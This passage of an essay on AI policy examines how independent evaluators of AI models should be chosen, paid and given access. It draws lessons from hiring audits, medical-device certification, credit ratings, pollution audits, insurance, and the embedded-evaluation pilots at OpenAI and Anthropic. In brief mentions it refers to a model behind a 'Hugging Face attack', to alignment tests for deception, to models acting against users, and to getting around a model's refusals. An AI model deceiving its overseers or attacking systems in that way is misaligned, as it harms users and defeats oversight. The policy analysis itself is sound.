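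The definition was narrow partly because industry wanted it that way. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners. Some of them had followed the drafting and said that AI vendors and large employers lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had warned the city that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. The auditors then had to sell their services to clients who, as one of them explained, first wanted to know whether an audit was a good use of resources.

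For many clients, the fine was too small and too unlikely to outweigh the risk of publishing an audit. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as $547,500 a year. A published audit showing bias could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more, and nobody had promised employers any protection from one. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The same risk of being penalized for what a test finds can make an AI developer reluctant to test.

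### Audits that met the law and revealed little

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be "very easy" to pick rows from a client's data that gave excellent results, but denied ever doing so. The software vendors often held the data, and the law did not require them to share it. One client had no records of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

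Worse, Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows if an employer has too little real data. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits can't measure how the tool treats real people.

Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. When Gerchick and colleagues put all the missing applicants into one group in this way, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% could have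 been.

An audit of this kind also doesn't need many experts. Gemma Galdon Clavell and Rubén González Sendino work at Eticas.ai, a company that sells bias audits. Their 2025 paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describes a program they built to run the tests that the law requires. Automating a simple calculation is sensible, but a test that a program can run by itself won't support a new profession.

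The law did create other work. Groves and colleagues found firms that helped clients prepare for an audit, gave legal advice, or sold training in responsible AI. Two interviewees said this work paid better than the audit itself, which a client might buy once a year or only once. Some interviewees didn't want to be called auditors because they thought an independent auditor shouldn't give advice. The mandate therefore drew some skilled people into the field, but they could earn more by preparing companies for audits than by conducting them.

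Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment just to comply with a law. Assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes, he said. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued in the same report that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show.

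New York's experience is consistent with both views because the city set such a low minimum requirement. An AI law that required weeks of testing by a team including a virologist would cost developers far more than one that accepted a multiple-choice quiz, but it would give evaluators a reason to employ virologists.

### When the state checked the city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement, calling it "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's help line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told the caller to complain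 to the employer.

The department had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and how employers published the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, one of the three busiest auditors under the law, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

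The department could have asked the city's technology office for help with the 32 reviews, but didn't. A regulator that can't tell a good audit from a bad one gives firms no reason to pay for a good one. Checking a biology evaluation is much harder than checking a ratio, so governments that require AI testing will need some experts of their own.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It had said that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and it declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. That may now change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city's new mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capability, and that its commissioner has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. More than three years after the law took effect,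 tougher enforcement could still create the demand its supporters expected.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act fixes two of the weaknesses in New York's law. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so a company can't quietly exempt itself. Amazon and Zalando had to challenge their designations in court. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

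The first group had only 19 services, and there was no serious shortage of auditors. By the time the companies published the first reports in late 2024, big accounting and consulting firms had won most of the largest contracts. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, one of the three busiest auditors of hiring software in New York, audited Wikipedia. A small specialist could therefore use experience from one mandate to win work under another, but most of the money probably went to firms that already had thousands of auditors.

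The auditors generally found that the platforms had met most of their duties and failed some. The overall verdicts are not very informative, because the Commission's rules require auditors to give a negative opinion whether a platform fails one duty or many.

The most important duty, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children's health, is also the hardest to audit. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment and held the right meetings. To judge whether the assessment was correct, the auditor would need to run its own experiments and have its own experts in child psychology or disinformation. The law doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and the platform gives auditors the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.

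Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann predicted some of this before the first reports came out. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), they warned that traditional auditors' standard methods, together with subcontracting and tight timetables, could crowd out more ambitious technical work. Illinois is likely to get a similar result, and may avoid a shortage of evaluators only because its law doesn't require the kind that are scarce.

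### Medical devices: a queue for approval

European rules on medical devices require much more of assessors. Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU, a private organisation called a notified body must certify the device. National authorities approve these bodies.

The weakness of the old system became clear when a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU passed a stricter Medical Device Regulation. It required notified bodies to have more clinical expertise and to apply for approval again, which reduced their number. It also increased their work, because manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years.

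The EU first postponed the start of the new rules by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. By January 2023, when the Commission proposed a further extension, the EU had 36 approved notified bodies. Manufacturers held 22,793 certificates under the old rules, of which 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate, the Commission expected them to issue about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of what manufacturers needed.

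MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers and wanted more time, reported in 2022 that certification was taking 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old rules. Many manufacturers caused part of the delay themselves by applying late or sending in incomplete files. But even well-prepared companies couldn't all have got certificates from 36 bodies in time.

The change was even sharper for diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV. Under the old rules, manufacturers could certify most tests themselves, and only about 8% needed a notified body. The new rules raised that share to around 80%. In October 2021, seven months before the new rules were due to apply, the EU had six approved notified bodies for diagnostics, in three countries. It delayed those deadlines too.

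The mandate did eventually create more assessors. The EU had about 50 notified bodies for medical devices by 2025, eight years after it passed the regulation. This supports the view that demand creates supply, but AI developers release several generations of models in eight years.

### Defence contractors: a year's head start

The US Defense Department has a similar problem with cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, and most of them have graded themselves. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later put its score at −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score for almost a year, and by then the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

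The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) replaces many of these self-assessments with outside ones. The first version, in 2020, would have required outside certification of around 300,000 contractors. A year later the department cut back this requirement and let companies that hold only basic contract information continue to assess themselves. In its final programme rule, published in 2024, the department estimated that 76,598 companies would need a certificate from an approved assessment organisation.

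The department also introduced the requirement in stages, saying that it wanted to allow time to train enough assessors. From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require a self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, contracts were due to normally require outside certification. The strictest level was to follow in 2027 and full application in 2028.

There were about 80 approved organisations when the first phase began, or one for about every 950 companies. A certificate lasts three years, so around 25,500 companies will eventually need an assessment each year. To meet that demand, 80 organisations would each have to complete more than one assessment every working day. By late 2025, assessment firms were warning of waits of several months, though they profit from urgency. Either the number of approved organisations will have to grow several times over, or each organisation will have to become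 much larger.

Unlike a frontier AI evaluation, a CMMC assessment uses a published list of requirements, and assessors need skills that thousands of security professionals already have. The department can train more assessors with a course and an exam. Training an expert on dangerous viruses takes far longer, so a year's notice would do less to increase the supply of AI evaluators.

### Making deadlines and exemptions hard to abuse

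Phasing in a requirement helps only if evaluators and their customers believe the dates. When the EU moved its medical-device deadlines for the second time, manufacturers that had paid early for a new certificate lost part of their advantage over those that had waited. An AI evaluator that hired people for January 2028 would lose more if Illinois postponed its audits, because it would have to pay staff who had no audits to do. Evaluators would then sensibly wait to see whether the next deadline moved before hiring for it.

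The EU reduced this problem by attaching conditions to the 2023 extension. Higher-risk devices got until the end of 2027 and others until the end of 2028, but only if the manufacturer had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by September 2024. The manufacturer also couldn't make significant changes to the device's design. The extension kept useful devices on sale and pushed manufacturers to apply for assessment, but it also lets some devices stay on the market under the old, weaker rules until 2028, 11 years after the EU decided to replace those rules.

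Narrowing a law can make a shortage of evaluators manageable, provided that someone other than the regulated firm decides who is covered. The Defense Department cut the number of companies that need outside assessors by about three-quarters, and it states in each contract which level of assessment applies. New York City let employers decide for themselves whether they met the law's definition, and demand for audits almost disappeared. AI laws that define coverage by computing operations and revenue are closer to the Defense Department's approach.

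A legislature could also limit an AI mandate at first to the risks that enough people know how to test. Cyberattacks might come first, because many more people can test a model's hacking skills than its knowledge of nerve agents. That would produce good tests sooner, but the law could then leave out chemical weapons for years for lack of testers, because nobody would train to do tests that the law didn't require. Setting a fixed date for adding each risk would give people a reason to start training.

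Temporary exemptions are safest when they expire automatically. A defence contractor that scores at least 80% on its CMMC assessment and meets certain essential requirements can get a conditional certificate and begin work. It then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps, or the certificate lapses. The EU's exception for AI developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is looser, because a developer can use it again for its next model if its search fails.

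A stricter version, modeled on the medical-device extension, would allow the exception only if the developer had signed a contract for a later test, and would withdraw it if the test didn't take place. This would still be riskier than the extension was for medical devices, because old hip implants had already passed a weaker check and surgeons had used them for years, whereas a new AI model has no such history. A developer that releases one under the exception should at least have to limit who can use it until the outside test is done.

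## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A testing law with firm deadlines can still produce weak tests if developers choose their own evaluators, because a developer that gets a harsh report one year can hire a different evaluator the next. Illinois lets each developer hire its auditor, signatories to the EU code appoint their own outside testers, and California lets a company pay the IVO that assesses it.

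An evaluator paid by the companies it tests can lose money by reporting flaws. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, each paying $1 million a year, and finds a serious flaw in one client's model. If it reports the flaw bluntly, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves and the evaluator loses five years of that client's fees, or $5 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million. If it plays the flaw down, there is perhaps a 1% chance that an accident exposes this and ruins the evaluator, which would then lose five years of fees from all five clients, or $25 million. The expected loss is $250,000. With these invented numbers, the evaluator's expected loss is ten times larger if it reports the flaw bluntly.

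Letting developers choose and pay their evaluators can affect the results even if nobody is corrupt. Honest evaluators differ in how they read ambiguous evidence, such as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers keep rehiring the evaluators who lean towards the reassuring reading, the others will shrink or close. The field then becomes more lenient even if no evaluator changes how it reads evidence.

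An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR has little to gain from this remark, because it makes METR's own reports less persuasive, but it isn't evidence that METR has softened a finding.

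METR needs access to models to test them, and developers decide when it gets that access and whether anything useful is withheld. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. A reform that replaced developers' funding but left them in control of access would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Credit ratings before 2008

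Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the big American agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bond ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that who pays an evaluator affects its judgment, although it comes from only two firms.

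The consequences were much worse when banks began packaging mortgages into securities. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank paid an agency to rate each package, and could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought the package didn't deserve the top rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

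Besides the conflict of interest, another cause was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to keep making it. As Scholl points out, a strict agency would have lost market share immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones took years to arrive and never threatened their survival.

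### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from pollution audits of factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution board.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

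- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors evidently knew what number their clients needed.

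Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

Some auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on the factories assigned to them but continued to give false readings for the factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

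But Duflo and her colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A central pool might not work without the repeat measurements, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and nobody checking might invent readings without visiting the factory. Repeat measurements could also have achieved most of the improvement by themselves, with factories still choosing and paying their auditors. The accuracy bonus came a year after the other changes, but its separate effect is hard to measure because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

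The package would also be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the result with the legal limit, but a second evaluator who reruns a set of questions about viruses may disagree with the first about whether the answers would help a terrorist. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors. Random assignment makes much less difference when there are only a handful of developers and two or three organisations that can test for a particular danger.

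### Regulatory markets

Gujarat's pollution board decided what to measure and how. Governments know much less about testing AI, so some researchers want to leave the methods to private firms. The best-known version of this proposal is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Clark was then at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, and Hadfield later advised on California's November proposals.

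In the proposed system, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. One regulator could analyse data from the cars to spot dangerous behaviour, while another might find a cheaper method. Every car company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. A regulator could have the power to fine its clients.

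Clark and Hadfield want these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how safe they make their clients, since any regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence. The government would need to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can count car accidents every month and use the counts to compare regulators. But the number of pandemics caused with an AI model's help should be zero every year, so a regulator that does nothing will have the same record as an excellent one until a pandemic happens. The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests, which is the job the system was supposed to hand over.

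Clark and Hadfield also concede that competition might fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients that it could lose. Frontier AI is uncomfortably close to this case. An evaluator with only two big clients has a strong financial reason not to upset either one.

Clark and Hadfield would have the government set the targets. Connecticut's pilot leaves even that to the private regulators, subject to the state's approval.

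### Paying for vigilance

A licensed regulator still needs a reason to look hard for danger. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of a regulatory market to work out what the government should pay for. The players are private regulators and AI companies, and the government only sets the payments.

Each regulator first decides whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A low-quality regulator never catches an unsafe company, while a high-quality one spends more on tools and staff and, in the paper's main example, has a 60% chance of catching one.

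The companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to do safety work. They are racing one another to market, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. A company can follow one of three strategies: always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality.

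Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator is paid only for catching unsafe companies. Under "vigilant incentives", every regulator gets a payment, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when quality costs 1 and the payment is 1.2, as in the paper's main example.

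| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant pay, high-quality regulator | Vigilant pay, low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | –1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | –0.28 | 0 | –0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | –1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail when companies adjust their behaviour to the regulator. A high-quality regulator deters its companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses the 1 it spent on quality. A larger bounty doesn't help because the regulator never collects it. The regulator therefore stops spending on quality, and the companies stop being safe.

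Vigilant pay rewards the regulator for deterring companies from unsafe behaviour. The high-quality regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. The low-quality one has to return the payment because its companies were unsafe and it didn't notice. If low-quality regulators catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of quality. If they caught unsafe companies half the time, it would need to be about a third larger than that cost, because they would sometimes keep the money by luck.

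Vigilant pay has a weakness too. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Regulators then become complacent, and companies can go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers. Vigilant pay produced many high-quality regulators and much more safety than bounties did, but this cycle kept some companies unsafe.

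The result also depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed, which takes some independent testing, though perhaps not much. Gujarat's engineers repeated only a sample of the measurements, and that was enough to make every auditor worry that theirs would be checked. Auditors there received a fixed fee whatever they found, which worked a little like vigilant pay.

More importantly for this question, companies in the model don't reward lenient regulators with more business. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for an evaluator they thought would be lenient. The model therefore shows how a government should pay an evaluator, but not what happens when the developer also pays.

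The warning about bounties also applies to evaluators that receive no government money. Bova and colleagues point out that reputation can work like a bounty if evaluators earn trust and win more work by reporting unsafe behaviour. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming discovery than after a year of competent but uneventful tests. Independence from developers doesn't remove this bias towards alarming findings, which is the opposite of the developers' bias.

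### If the developer keeps paying

Having developers pay evaluators is attractive because developers have the money, they cause the risk, and nobody needs to create a new institution to collect and distribute the fees. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes IVOs, accepts that this is dangerous without supervision. He told CNBC that evaluators dependent on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes that the government license evaluators and have the power to revoke their licences.

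Scholl thinks this remedy has already failed, since the government had also recognised the rating agencies. He adds that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. An AI regulator would face an extreme form of the same problem. If only one licensed evaluator could test for biological weapons, revoking its licence would end the tests.

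Freedman has also argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from politics, according to Scholl. The evaluator would establish what a model can do, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. Scholl replies that people still fight over vaccines even though scientists have established that they are safe. This objection is less convincing, because a legislature is better off with a reliable account of what a model can do even if the facts don't settle the political argument.

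Evidence from Gujarat helps settle the disagreement about licences. The state certified its auditors under the old system, but most violations still went unreported. Certification worked much better when combined with regular repeat measurements. Freedman's approach could therefore work if the licensing agency checked a sample of evaluators' findings, but California's SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to give the state its findings on a particular company, so the agency may not have them to check.

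### A pooled fund

A fund would break the direct link between a developer and its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10–50 million per company. Ten million dollars would pay for up to ten audits at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

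The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need a record of red teaming and good security, and would have to move to a different developer after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed the first of these bodies to inspect and insure steam boilers.

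The boiler owners wanted strict inspectors because their own boilers put them in danger. AI developers have less reason to want them, and they would still pay for the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers founded. If contributions were voluntary, a few large companies could threaten to leave after a critical report, so together they would have the power that each has now. A compulsory levy would deal with this better, but it would need a law.

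A fund also can't make a developer give evaluators access. An evaluator with a generous grant but four days' access to a model is only a little better off than SecureBio was with Astra.

### Assignment by the state

A government could choose the evaluator and have the developer pay a fixed fee, an approach California's panel has asked the state to consider. The United States nearly did this for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. In the final Dodd–Frank Act, Congress instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

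Scholl objects that random assignment gives licensed evaluators little reason to invest in better tests, because they all get an equal share of the work. The state could address this by giving more work to evaluators whose findings held up when someone repeated the tests. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy instead of for the developer's favour.

Making the state good at choosing evaluators is harder. A lottery could send a network-intrusion specialist to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses, so officials would have to match evaluators to risks. They would also have to recognise good work, and New York City's regulator struggled to recognise bad hiring audits, which are much simpler to judge than AI evaluations. Officials can also have reasons to want a lenient or hostile report, particularly about a company that matters to the local economy or has annoyed the governor.

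### Insurers who bear the losses

In an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that developers carry liability insurance. This would make the insurer responsible for the evaluation, and the insurer loses money when the evaluation is wrong. It could employ the same kind of specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO), or hire an outside evaluator. It would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client to a cheaper rival if it overestimated the risk.

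Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories at its start because they were paying for buildings that burned down and needed reliable information about electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that ruined credit ratings. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they want a strict test. That incentive may be weaker for AI, because the victims of an AI cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

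Insurance would also give the evaluator a reason to keep watching the model after release, because the insurer could face a claim at any time. The insurer could raise the premium for a model that was difficult to test, or require fixes before renewing the policy. The state would set minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay claims, as governments already do for car insurance.

Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement, as Weil acknowledges. The insurance group AIG sold contracts that protected investors against losses on mortgage-related securities, misjudged the risk, and needed a government rescue in 2008.

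Catastrophes are a more serious problem because no insurer could pay for one. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $5,000 billion. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million. A programme of biology tests that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society and $5 million to the insurer. The premium would accurately reflect the insurer's expected loss, but would be far too low to reflect society's.

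Even the $10 million figure depends on knowing that the chance is 1 in 1,000. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, not an exact probability. They insured satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and formed pools to cover nuclear reactors after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But under that Act, private insurers initially covered $60 million per accident, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total. The nuclear example shows that insurers will cover a new technology if somebody else bears the catastrophic losses.

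Weil accepts that insurance alone can't deal with the largest risks. He suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, that the government cover losses above the insurable limit, and that developers pay punitive damages for near misses. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses mostly reduce catastrophic risk as well. This is persuasive for containment, since the failures behind the Hugging Face attack could also lead to something much worse, but less so for biological weapons. An insurer that pays for hacked servers every month has good reason to hire network-intrusion specialists, but it may never see a small biological claim that would justify hiring a virologist.

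### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The companies are acting before governments choose among these systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Their arrangements show that changing payment alone achieves little.

Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty directly to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, CNBC reports. Accenture also has a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Anthropic's models to large companies, so it has more to lose from a quarrel than the evaluation fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, though the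 comparison doesn't mean that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic.

Anthropic is also talking to METR and other nonprofits that plan to pilot parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR can afford this because it has donors. An evaluator without donors would have to accept the developer's money or not take part.

OpenAI began with a September document that set out four areas for assessors to test and seven principles, including time for the developer to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety claims are wrong, particularly if a release is due in the meantime.

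In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this account and says close work with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its approach.

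Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if the remaining staff believe Balesni, they will be careful around evaluators even if he is mistaken. Evaluators would then lose useful information, because employees often know which test was rushed or which monitor keeps failing. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. They have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

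OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so an unreasonable refusal would embarrass OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

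Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the board committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public wouldn't.

Under Apollo's contract, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That is a useful promise, though Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is withholding a document for security reasons or to hide an embarrassing result when it can't see the document. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of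 its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo has already had reason to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would also be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

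Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's owners know that the developer they are assessing might make another, and no rule about evaluation fees would remove that temptation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which suit this problem better.

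Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but haven't agreed on the details. Transluce's first pilot runs until about mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company for that access. This would create the soft pressure that Saurous described.

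## Why are expert testers scarce, and why does progress in AI make it worse?

In some of the most dangerous subjects, such as virology, few people know enough to design a good test. Many of those who do can't take part because they lack a security clearance, own shares in a developer or are busy when the model is ready. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund, or having a state assign them to developers, doesn't supply these experts.

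Progress in AI makes the shortage of expert testers worse. Once models answer the easier questions correctly, evaluators need harder questions, rarer experts and longer experiments, and the next model may make the results out of date.

### What a domain expert does

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A machine-learning engineer can send the model thousands of questions, get around its refusals and count the answers. But an engineer would probably pick the most frightening questions. A virologist knows that a frightening step may be in any textbook, and that the step where most beginners fail sounds dull.

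The choice of what to test matters because nobody can test for everything. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written as advice to the US government, says that developers and evaluators have too few resources to check for every harmful biological ability. It recommends starting with abilities that could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, and identifying them takes an expert.

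The expert then turns the threat into a task with a marking scheme, and it is easy to make mistakes in doing so. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied how much models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In one virology task, the instructions for human participants left out a section worth three of the ten marks, so the researchers could score people only on the other seven. This makes the comparison between people and models harder to interpret.

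Experts also judge whether an answer would work. A model can write a confidently worded laboratory plan that fails at the third step, and a beginner won't notice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a real laboratory. Novices who used AI models asked for their first materials sooner than novices who had only the internet, but they were about equally likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. An engineer without training in biology would have had much the same trouble spotting these errors.

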